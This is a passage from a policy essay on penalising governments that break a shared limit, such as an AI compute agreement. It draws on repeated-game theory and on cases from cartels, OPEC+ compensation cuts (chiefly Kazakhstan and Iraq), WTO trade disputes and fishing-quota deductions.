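B gains from lying when the payment exceeds about 2.3. But in the repeated version of Gan's game, it took a payment of 3.2 to deter a government with a δ of 0.8 if inspectors flagged 32 percent of cheaters and 5 percent of compliant states. A payment large enough to stop A from cheating can therefore give B a reason to lie.

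The threat of permanent racing doesn't invite false accusations in this way. B would lose 7.5 if the panel believed a false accusation, so B would make one only if it already wanted to race and needed a pretext.

False accusations also weaken deterrence. If B accuses A in every period, whatever its spies find, and the panel can't tell true accusations from false ones, A has no reason to comply. Raising the payment to make up for poor detection only gives B more reason to accuse.

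### Why the accuser shouldn't profit

In *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion* (1998), Matsushima and Kandori study firms that have agreed to keep prices high but can secretly undercut each other. A firm whose sales drop may suspect a rival when firms with normal sales have no reason to. Matsushima and Kandori construct equilibria in which the firms voluntarily tell each other what they have observed, which allows firms that are patient enough to keep cooperating.

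The difficulty is making these reports honest. Compte (1998), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, points out that a player won't want to trigger a sanction that also hurts it. A government that expects its report to start a race will therefore keep quiet, while one that expects to profit from reporting will report too often. The simplest remedy is to make the reporter's payoff independent of its report.

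With three players, removing the incentive for false accusations needn't waste anything. Obara (2005) explains in *Folk Theorem with Communication* that in the schemes of Compte and of Matsushima and Kandori, a payment from one player to another sometimes depends only on what the remaining players report. For example, if C reports that A has cheated, A pays B. B can't influence the payment, and C gets nothing from it.

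With two players, only B can report on A. If B must not profit, nobody can receive A's payment, so A in effect burns 3.2. The temptation to forgive then returns, because A would give B 1 to withdraw the report, and both would be better off. If B expects such an offer, it can again profit from inventing accusations.

Compte shows that two players can still almost always get close to the best outcome if they delay their reports. Suppose B checks A secretly in each period, with the error rates above. If B reports every time, A has to burn 3.2 after each bad result, so an innocent A loses 0.32 on average over two periods. Suppose instead that B reports only after two periods, and A pays only if both results were bad. An innocent A pays in only one of every 400 pairs of periods. But cheating in a single period raises the chance of paying by only 1.35 percentage points, so the payment must be about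 81 to deter it. An innocent A's average loss over two periods still falls from 0.32 to 0.20.

A payment of 81 is far above the ceiling of 7.5 for a government with a δ of 0.8, so this scheme would need much more patient governments, with a δ of about 0.97. Delay also uses up the response window. And A must not learn the interim results of the checks, because if it knew the first result was clean, it could cheat safely in the second period. Obara describes this as a general problem when one player's evidence contains clues about another's.

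*Approximate efficiency in repeated games with side-payments and correlated signals* (Chan and Zhang, 2016) solves this problem with side bets between the players. The player who loses a bet pays more than the other receives, but patient players rarely have to pay, so little is wasted. The scheme judges behavior by the payoffs that players report, which suits firms that can see their own profits. It suits AI agreements less well, because a government may not feel any harm from a rival's secret training run until the rival is far ahead. *Self-Evident Events and the Value of Linking* (Chan and Zhang, 2021) shows that delay can't remove any loss that has become self-evident to the group by the end of a period.

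Obara's own solution works for two players whose evidence is related. Each announces what it saw, and a false announcement is likely to conflict with the other player's. For example, B could submit satellite estimates of the power use at one of A's declared sites, and A could submit its meter readings, before either sees the other's figures. If B invented a surge, its estimates wouldn't match A's readings. But A would also need a reason to submit honest readings, and the method does little for a site that A says doesn't exist.

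### Cartels that reported their own sales

Some cartels have avoided the problem of accusations by having each member report its own sales. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) describes how the five main producers of lysine, an animal feed additive, ran a cartel in the early 1990s. Each company had a sales quota and reported its sales every month to an executive at Ajinomoto, one of the five, who compiled a scorecard for their quarterly meetings. A company that had sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from those that had sold less than theirs.

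The citric acid cartel, which operated from 1991 to 1995, had a similar "buy-back" system and hired Swiss auditors to check the reports. In November 1991, its members decided that Haarmann and Reimer had to buy 7,000 tons from Archer Daniels Midland, and it seems to have done so. *How Do Cartels Operate?*, which draws on about 20 European Commission decisions from 2000 to 2004, also describes buy-backs that compensated cartel members.

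These cartels were illegal, so their members, like two rival powers, could not ask a court to collect the compensation. Members didn't always report honestly. Cheil, another lysine producer, said it had given the others misleading figures, and Ajinomoto hid 3,500 tons from the auditors. But Harrington and Skrzypacz judge the lysine agreement largely successful, and in the citric acid cartel production stayed very close to the plan. In a carbonless paper cartel, the European Commission later compared the reported sales with actual sales and found the reports accurate.

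Harrington and Skrzypacz use a model to explain why a company might admit to overselling. Each firm pays a fixed amount for every unit it reports selling, and the others share the money. With five firms and a charge of $100 per ton, a firm that takes a one-ton sale from a rival pays $100 and gives up the $25 it would have received from the rival's payment, so it has less reason to cut its price.

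A firm would save $100 by hiding a ton of sales. To prevent this, the firms make the cartel more likely to collapse when total reported sales are low. If a collapse would cost a firm $10 million, each hidden ton has to raise the chance of collapse by at least 1 in 100,000. Firms don't exaggerate their sales either, because a total higher than customers could possibly have bought also puts the cartel at risk.

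The scheme works only if total demand is fairly predictable. Otherwise, honest reports would often add up to a low total, and the cartel would collapse too often to be worth joining. In a simple version with five firms and demand equally likely to fall anywhere within a range, the top of the range must be less than 1.67 times the bottom. Harrington and Skrzypacz found little evidence that real cartels discussed what would make them collapse. They assume members understood the risk without discussing it.

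For AI, chips are the closest equivalent to total sales. If factory records show deliveries of a million chips to the two countries, and their declarations add up to 950,000, somebody is probably hiding chips. This check would require records from manufacturers that neither government could pressure, and fairly predictable losses from breakage and smuggling. Computing activity has no such total, because whether one country's chips sit idle or run a forbidden training job doesn't change what the other country's chips can do. Self-reports could therefore help show how many chips a country has, but not what it does with them.

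The cartel model also relies on every firm fearing a collapse, but a government close to a decisive lead might welcome the collapse of an AI agreement. And if 50,000 chips went missing, inspectors wouldn't know which country had hidden them, so the punishment would have to fall on both countries, and both would want to cancel it.

### Five ways to weaken the incentive

The reporting problem is easier if somebody other than the victim supplies the evidence, or if the victim receives less. Both approaches have costs.

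| Design | Can a false accuser profit? | Cost in deterrence | Does the victim still want to collect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic triggers from agreed sensors | Only by tampering with them | Hidden sites have no sensors | Yes |
| Findings by a neutral inspectorate | Only from inspectors' mistakes | Secret intelligence counts for less | Yes |
| Charge for failed accusations | Not if the charge is high enough | Some true suspicions go unreported | Yes |
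| Payment capped at proven harm | Yes, but less | Large if detection is weak | Yes |
| Payment into a joint safety fund | Only if it benefits from the fund | Large if the two sides settle privately | Less, or not at all |

**Sensors.** Harack and colleagues conclude that governments can't reliably learn from outside what computations a rival is running. They propose installing special-purpose verification hardware in data centers and setting up a jointly checked data center to analyze sensitive information without revealing it. They think such a system could be ready within a few years if governments made a serious effort. A treaty could then require payment whenever the equipment recorded a violation, so neither side would have to accuse the other. But B would gain 3.2 by hacking a sensor at one of A's sites and setting it off, so both sides would need to be able to examine the equipment.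 A hidden cluster would have no sensors, so finding it would still depend largely on intelligence.

**A neutral inspectorate.** B's intelligence could start an inspection, but only the inspectors' finding would trigger a payment. Park (2009), in *Enforcing International Trade Agreements with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, finds a similar role for the World Trade Organization when countries suspect each other of hidden trade barriers. If each country punishes based on its own secret evidence, the punishments must give it no reason to lie. A neutral body's public findings remove this constraint, even if the body knows no more than the countries do. The countries can then use short, one-sided punishments, which are best when punishment is seldom needed. In Park's numerical comparison, the neutral body helps most when its evidence is fairly accurate.

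An inspectorate also serves as the third player that the theory requires. Park doubts that other countries would play this role, because they have little reason to antagonize the accused over a violation that doesn't affect them. A hidden AI project could endanger those countries too, but few have the satellites or spies to find one. The inspectorate shouldn't keep any of the payments, because it would then profit from finding violations.

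B could still profit from inspectors' mistakes. If each inspection wrongly flags an innocent country 5 percent of the time, B gains 0.16 on average by requesting one, even if it knows that A has complied. Twenty requests, the yearly limit for challenge inspections in the MIRI draft, would bring in about 3.2. A fee of 0.3 per request would make a request unprofitable unless B thought A was at least 16 percent likely to be cheating.

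Charging B for failed accusations can make false ones unprofitable. In the panel example, if the payment for a violation is 3.2, it is enough for B to pay 0.4 whenever the panel rejects an accusation. A higher charge gives a wider margin but discourages honest accusations. Suppose the panel accepts half of all true accusations, and the charge is 1 on top of the lost credibility. B would then accuse A only if it thought a violation was at least 42 percent likely, and A could cheat as long as it kept B's suspicion below that level. The charge shouldn't go to A, because A could then earn money by building something that looked like a secret data center and waiting for B to accuse it.

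An agreement could cap the payment at the harm the victim can prove, much as the WTO typically authorizes retaliation only in proportion to the injury. In the repeated version of Gan's game, a period of cheating lowers the victim's payoff by 1.9, so a cap at that level would make B's false accusation unprofitable in the first example. But it would also be too low to deter A. At a δ of 0.8, a payment of 1.9 deters cheating only if inspectors flag cheaters at least 46 percentage points more often than compliant states, and in the example the difference is only 27. In practice the cap could be much lower than 1.9, since the victim may not be able to prove any harm from a hidden cluster that inspectors find before it finishes training.

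A joint safety fund could collect the penance and pass only part of it to the victim. The International Steel Agreement of 1926 had a similar fund. According to Harrington and Skrzypacz, a country that produced more than its quota owed the fund $4 per excess ton, while a country that produced less received $2 for each ton it fell short. In the first example, if A paid 3.2 into a joint safety fund and B received only half, B would no longer profit from inventing an accusation. But A and B could then settle privately. A would pay up to 3.2 to have the case dropped, and B would accept anything above 1.6. A settlement of 1.7 would be too small to deter cheating.

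The same choice remains if the money is spent on safety research that helps both countries. Suppose each country values the research at half its cost. A payment of 3.2 then costs A only 1.6 net, so the treaty would have to require 6.4 to deter A as well as before. B would gain 3.2 from that research, which gives it as much reason to lie as a direct payment of 3.2 would.

The fund could instead benefit other countries. A and B would still prefer a private settlement, so the treaty would have to let the other countries veto such a settlement, as the punishers can under penance-m. Those countries would have a reason to want A found guilty, so the inspectors would have to be independent of them too.

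## Have states and firms that broke shared limits paid for it?

Some states and firms have paid, but mostly when the payment was small or somebody else could take it without their consent. The most useful current example is in oil, where countries that exceed their production quotas have to produce below them later.

### How compensation works in OPEC+

OPEC+ combines OPEC, a group of oil-exporting countries, with Russia and other producers. Its members limit their output to keep the price up, which tempts each to pump more while the others hold back. In early 2025 they were withholding 5.85 million barrels per day, about 5.7 percent of world supply, according to RTÉ's *OPEC+ issues new plan for oil cuts to compensate for overproduction*.

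Eight OPEC+ members that had made extra cuts also agreed to make up for any overproduction since January 2024. A country that pumps 100,000 barrels a day over its limit for one month can make up for it by pumping 100,000 barrels a day below the limit for another month, or 50,000 below it for two. Each country submits a month-by-month schedule of these compensating cuts to OPEC's secretariat, and a committee of ministers monitors compliance.

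The OPEC+ rule is closer to Kyoto's than to Linear Compensation, because the other members' quotas don't rise. Those members still gain when a violator cuts its output to compensate, since lower supply raises the price of the oil they sell. But Kyoto multiplied the shortfall by 1.3, while OPEC+ requires a violator to cut only as many barrels as it overproduced. A country that sells a million extra barrels this year and a million fewer next year has in effect taken an interest-free loan from its partners, and it still owns the oil it left in the ground. Unless the price rises in the meantime, the country can come out slightly ahead by cheating, even if it later makes up for every barrel.

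### Who made up for overproduction

In September 2025, six Opec+ countries still had to compensate for 4.779 million b/d of overproduction. Argus Media's *Opec+ overproducers update compensation plans* (2025) explains that this figure is the sum of 19 monthly excesses, which averaged 252,000 b/d. The excess oil came to about 145 million barrels, worth almost $9 billion at early January 2026 prices.

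Kazakhstan was responsible for 55 percent of the overproduction that OPEC+ countries had to make up for, or 2.63 million of 4.779 million barrels per day, according to Interfax's *OPEC+ 'volunteers' must compensate 4.8 mln bpd of overproduction by July 2026* (2025). It planned to make up for only 3 percent of its share by the end of 2025 and the rest in the first half of 2026. Iraq had the second-largest share, 1.4 million, and planned to spread its cuts roughly evenly across the months.

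By January 2026, four countries had pledged larger cuts that would reach 829,000 b/d by June, three times what they had cut in December (Gnana, 2026, *Four Opec+ producers plan to triple compensation cuts by June*). Kazakhstan was to provide 669,000 b/d of this.

The countries revised their schedules repeatedly. The table combines figures from S&P Global (2025), the Interfax report on the September schedule, Interfax's *OPEC publishes new compensation schedules for four overproducing countries* (2026), TASS's *OPEC+ states to compensate for 3.797 mbd of excess oil production* (2026) and Mazumder's *OPEC+ members update compensation plans* (2026). The amounts are sums of monthly cuts, in millions of barrels per day.

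| Schedule | Total | Kazakhstan | Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 4.57 | 1.30 | 1.93 |
| September 2025 | 4.78 | 2.63 | 1.40 |
| January 2026 | 4.57 | 3.54 | 0.77 |
| February 2026 | 4.33 | 3.49 | 0.61 |
| April 2026 | 3.80 | 3.17 | 0.42 |

The total changed little during 2025, but Kazakhstan's share rose from 28 percent to more than three-quarters. Countries with small amounts to make up mostly did so. Saudi Arabia, which had 15,000 b/d left in April 2025, had finished by September.

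Iraq delivered part of the compensation it had promised. It was 70,000 b/d over its quota in March 2025. By November it was producing about 170,000 b/d below its target, more than the 130,000 b/d it had promised in September, according to Argus Media. But in January 2026 it produced 24,000 b/d more than its quota and promised compensation allowed.

Kazakhstan delivered almost none of the compensation it pledged. In November 2025 it was 170,000 barrels a day above its oil production target, and Argus described it as "yet to deliver" on its pledges. S&P Global quotes the energy ministry blaming the excess on the technical process of expanding Tengiz, the country's largest oil field, and promising to compensate for it.

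The government may have found it hard to cut output even when it tried. A consortium of foreign companies runs Tengiz and had just spent $49 billion expanding it. Argus Media reported that in early 2025 the ministry asked the foreign operators at Tengiz and another field for sharp cuts, and hoped to bring national output down to 1.45 million b/d in March. Instead, Kazakhstan exceeded its quota that month by 332,000 b/d.

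### From penance to mutual punishment

In March 2025, the eight countries confirmed that they would start raising output in April, by 138,000 b/d, citing a healthier market. But sources told Reuters that Kazakhstan's overproduction had angered other members and was one of the deciding factors, according to RTÉ. In April, the eight announced another increase of 411,000 b/d for May, three times what they had originally planned. Oil prices fell by almost $15 a barrel in the first nine days of April, although new American tariffs also contributed.

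If the sources were right, the group was moving from penance towards mutual punishment. Cheaper oil hurts the violator, but it also hurts members that kept to their limits. The evidence that punishment was the motive is limited, because the sources were anonymous and some members may have wanted to sell more oil anyway. The group also kept its compensation schedules, so it didn't abandon penance entirely.

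The increases don't seem to have disciplined Kazakhstan. In February 2025 it produced 1.767 million b/d, about 300,000 more than its quota of 1.468 million. By November the excess had fallen to 170,000, but more than two-thirds of that improvement came from a higher quota. Higher quotas also helped the United Arab Emirates. S&P Global noted that the country had been overproducing but had relatively little to make up for, after its partners agreed to raise the baseline for its quota by 300,000 b/d.

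Promises of compensation may also have been useful to the other members, even if those members doubted the promises. If carried out, the cuts scheduled for May 2025 would have offset all but 33,000 b/d of that month's increase. The group could therefore raise its quotas and still tell buyers that supply would barely grow. Traders and analysts were skeptical and told S&P Global that members had generally not kept earlier promises of this kind.

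### Compensation or lost output?

A country can produce less without making amends. Kazakhstan met its quota in December 2025 for the first time in several months, but only because drones had attacked the terminal that loads most of its exports. *OPEC's discipline sets tone for 2026* (ul-Haq and Hickin, 2026) calls this compliance unintentional. A fire at the Tengiz oil field on January 18 caused further disruption, according to the Polish research institute OSW (2026). Even so, TASS reported that Kazakhstan's January output was 260,000 barrels a day above the level allowed by its quota and promised compensation cuts.

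The war between the United States and Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, made the figures much harder to interpret. Iran disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, so several Gulf producers could not export most of their oil. Argus Media's *Opec+ 7 agrees to 188,000 b/d July target hike* (2026) estimates that Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Kuwait together produced almost 8.5 million b/d less than their targets in May. Iraq pumped 1.40 million b/d against a quota of 4.33 million. The trade magazine Petroleum Economist warns that such figures look like excellent compliance but have nothing to do with restraint.

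OPEC nevertheless seems to have counted some of this lost output as compensation. Under the February schedule, Iraq was to make up 614,000 b/d between January and June, and the UAE 193,000. In the revised April schedule, OPEC credited Iraq with 417,000 b/d for March alone and the UAE with 178,000, and required nothing more from either. Both had apparently cleared in one month of war what they had expected to make up gradually by June. The UAE left OPEC and OPEC+ on May 1 with nothing left on its schedule.

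This lost output was a poor substitute for penance. Iraq and the UAE did not give up the sales voluntarily, and other Gulf producers that had kept to their limits couldn't ship their oil, so they could not benefit from the higher price. Countries that could still export, including Kazakhstan, gained instead. Iraq's cuts in the autumn of 2025 are much better evidence of real compensation, because Iraq made them before the war and roughly as promised.

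Under the April schedule, Kazakhstan promised to produce about 0.71 million b/d in May 2026, which was 879,000 b/d below its quota of 1.59 million. According to Petroleum Economist, it produced 1.86 million b/d.

### What happened after June 2026

All the schedules in the table ended in June 2026. On June 7, the seven remaining countries extended the deadline to the end of December, as Interfax's *OPEC+ oil production quota to increase by 188,000 bpd in July* (2026) reported. They also repeated that they intended to fully compensate for their overproduction since January 2024.

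They also kept raising quotas, and Kazakhstan's reached 1.628 million b/d in September. Haidar (2026), in *Kazakhstan OPEC+ Oil Production Target Rises After Output Agreement*, points out that this did not cancel Kazakhstan's obligation to make up for past excesses. If Kazakhstan delivered none of the cuts it had promised for April through June, it would have to produce about 425,000 b/d below its quota, or about a quarter less than the quota, in every month from July to December just to make up for those missed cuts.

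Export problems made OPEC+'s official output targets less meaningful. In September, the group left the targets unchanged for October, while actual output remained far below them. An analyst quoted in *OPEC+ Keeps October Oil Output Quotas Unchanged As Focus Shifts To 2027* (Birbayeva, 2026) said the group had very little power over how much oil reached the market.

By late November, the members were arguing mostly about their future quotas. OPEC+ had begun an independent review of each member's production capacity, which would help set the limits for 2027. After a meeting on November 29, Kazakhstan's energy ministry denied reports that it was unhappy with the assessment of its capacity and said it remained committed to the group's agreements (Birbayeva, 2026, *Kazakhstan and Six OPEC+ Countries Reaffirm Commitment to Oil Market Stability*). OPEC+ then delayed the review and kept existing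 quotas for another three months (Waters, *OPEC+ delays decision on production quotas*).

Basing quotas on capacity could reward Kazakhstan for the expansion that led it to break its limits. For almost two years, the country has neither compensated for breaking them nor left the agreement, and its partners have responded by setting new deadlines.

### Trade disputes: ending a breach or buying it

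The United States has twice paid trading partners after losing a case at the World Trade Organization. In 2005, Brazil won a final ruling that American support for cotton growers broke trade rules, but the United States did not fully comply. WTO arbitrators allowed Brazil to retaliate in 2009. Brazil calculated that it could impose up to $829 million in retaliation in 2010, partly by suspending American patents and copyrights.

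This threat was unusually credible because suspending patents could have given Brazilians cheaper medicines, whereas tariffs would have raised prices for them. Brazil could therefore have profited from part of the punishment, as the victim does in a penance strategy.

The two countries settled in 2010, before Brazil retaliated. The United States agreed to pay $147.3 million a year to support Brazil's cotton industry, less than a fifth of what Brazil could have taken in retaliation. The payments stopped in October 2013, and Brazil again considered retaliating. A year later, the United States made a final payment of $300 million, and Brazil dropped the case. Altogether it received roughly $800 million.

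From 2010 to 2013, the United States in effect paid Brazil for permission to continue the breach. Its 2014 farm law partly ended the breach by removing cotton from the main subsidy programs and tightening the terms of its export credit guarantees. But Brazil also promised not to challenge American cotton support while that law was in force, and in 2018 Congress made cotton growers eligible for the main programs again. The payments compensated Brazil but did not reliably make the United States keep to the limits.

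The payment over music copyright resulted in even less compliance. American law let many bars, restaurants and shops play broadcast music without paying the rights holders. In 2000, a WTO panel found that part of this exemption broke the rules, and arbitrators later put the European Union's loss at about 1.2 million euros a year. The EU asked for permission to retaliate but suspended the request while it negotiated. In 2003, the United States agreed to pay $3.3 million to cover three years, through December 2004.

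Congress didn't change the law, and the United States didn't renew the payments. It had paid about the estimated harm, with nothing extra for breaking the rules, so the payment worked like a license fee. After the payments stopped, the EU had little reason to start a trade dispute over about a million euros a year.

Neither case fully counts as penance, because penance by definition includes a return to restraint. A violator that could keep running a forbidden AI project for a yearly fee would be much more dangerous than a subsidized cotton grower, so an AI agreement would have to make the violator stop the project as well as pay.

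### Paying back fish

Fishing quotas allow a more automatic penalty, because an authority can deduct this year's excess from next year's quota. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) adopted such a rule in 1996 for bluefin tuna and North Atlantic swordfish. When a country exceeds its limit, ICCAT deducts the full excess from its next one. If the country exceeds its limit in two consecutive periods, ICCAT deducts at least 125 percent of the excess and can recommend that members restrict trade with it. In 1999, ICCAT told its members to stop importing bluefin from Equatorial Guinea, a member that was catching bluefin without a quota.

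The EU's 2009 fisheries control regulation set steeper penalties for large violations.

| Amount caught above the quota | Deduction, as a multiple of the excess |
|---|---|
| Up to 5% | 1.0 |
| 5–10% | 1.1 |
| 10–20% | 1.2 |
| 20–40% | 1.4 |
| 40–50% | 1.8 |
| More than 50% | 2.0 |

Repeated overfishing could raise the deduction by another half. If the excess was no more than 100 tonnes, the deduction equalled the excess. This is lenient towards small miscounts, which are hard to avoid when many boats share a quota.

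In one serious case, Spanish boats exceeded their 2010 mackerel quota by 19,621 tonnes. Under the rule, the European Commission doubled the excess and deducted 39,242 tonnes from Spain's quotas over the next five years. It didn't need Spain's agreement because it could simply give Spain a smaller quota. But the delay made the penalty milder. For a government with a discount factor δ of 0.9 per year, the five deductions weigh only about 1.4 times as much as the original excess.

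A deduction also deters overfishing only if inspectors are likely to notice it. Even if Spain had lost double the excess after a single year, a government with a δ of 0.9 would gain by overfishing if its chance of being caught was below about 56 percent.

The rule can miss much of the overfishing, as it did with bluefin tuna. The limit for the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean was 29,500 tonnes in 2007, but ICCAT's scientists estimated that boats caught about 61,000. Countries had reported much less, and ICCAT couldn't deduct unreported catch. The stock later recovered, but payback probably contributed little. ICCAT had also cut the limits sharply, put observers on boats and required documents tracking each fish from catch to market.

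Most deductions leave the fish in the sea, so other countries benefit only if the stock grows. The EU rules allow a direct transfer in one situation. If the Commission closes a shared fishery because some countries have overfished, it can take quota from them and give it to countries that lost the chance to use their own. This is close to penance in the form of compute quota, but it requires an authority that can adjust both sides' quotas.

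### Comparing the cases

| Case | Could others measure the breach? | Was guilt disputed? | Did the victim gain? | What backed the demand? | Did the violator pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's oil | Yes | No | Yes, through the price | Pressure from partners and the risk of a price war | Partly |
| Kazakhstan's oil | Yes | No | Hardly | The same | Hardly at all |
| American cotton subsidies | Yes, but the harm was harder to estimate | Until the final ruling | Yes | Brazil's right to retaliate | Yes, but the breach continued for years |
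| American music copyright | Yes, but the harm was harder to estimate | Until the ruling | For three years | A suspended request to retaliate | Only for three years |
| EU fishing quotas | Yes, if boats reported their catch | Seldom | Usually only if the stock grew | The Commission's control of future quotas | Yes, by deduction |
| Atlantic bluefin tuna | Poorly | Often, because catch figures were unreliable | Only if the stock grew | Deductions and import bans | Only for reported catches |

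Even clear evidence did not always lead violators to compensate. Kazakhstan admitted its overproduction but didn't make up for it, and Canada admitted missing its Kyoto target and withdrew from the protocol. Compensation was less likely when violations were hard to prove. ICCAT couldn't deduct unreported catches from later quotas, and North Korea could dispute what inspectors thought it had hidden.

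The demand for compensation also had to be backed by a credible threat. Brazil could gain from retaliating, and the European Commission could reduce a violator's quota without its cooperation. Kazakhstan's partners could hurt it mainly by lowering the price of oil, which would also have hurt them. But a credible threat may not be necessary when the compensation is small and the violator wants the agreement to last. That could explain why Saudi Arabia made up for its small excess, and why members of the citric acid cartel bought each other's surplus.

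These are only a few cases, and they differ in many ways. Iraq and Kazakhstan are the easiest to compare because they broke the same kind of limit and faced the same partners. But Kazakhstan had just opened an expensive new project that foreign companies ran, so obeying its quota would have been unusually costly. Its larger obligation may also have made compensation less likely.

An AI agreement would probably face the difficulty Kazakhstan had with private operators. A government that promised to shut down some of its companies' chips might meet resistance from firms that had just spent billions on them. A treaty could require each government to secure the legal power to shut them down before it signs.

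Evidence would be less consistent for AI than for oil. Inspectors could count chips in declared data centers about as well as analysts count barrels. A secret cluster would be more like unreported bluefin catch, which is missing from the official figures and so can't be deducted from a later quota.

AI violations also leave much less time for compensation. OPEC+ gave its members until the end of 2026 to make up for overproduction that began in January 2024. In Gan's example, a secret AI project could become decisive in 12 months or less, so a violator on a schedule like Kazakhstan's could win the AI race before most of its compensation was due.

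An AI treaty could also count bad luck as compensation if it measured only how much computing power the violator used. A power failure or a shortage of replacement chips might leave the violator using less than its quota, as the war did with Iraq. The treaty could avoid this mistake by counting only working chips that the violator switched off under inspection, or quota that the victim received.

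Two rival powers would have no body like the European Commission to adjust their quotas. Deposits or operating licenses for chips could serve a similar purpose, but both governments would have to hand over control of them before anyone cheated. Otherwise, they would be in much the same position as Kazakhstan's partners.
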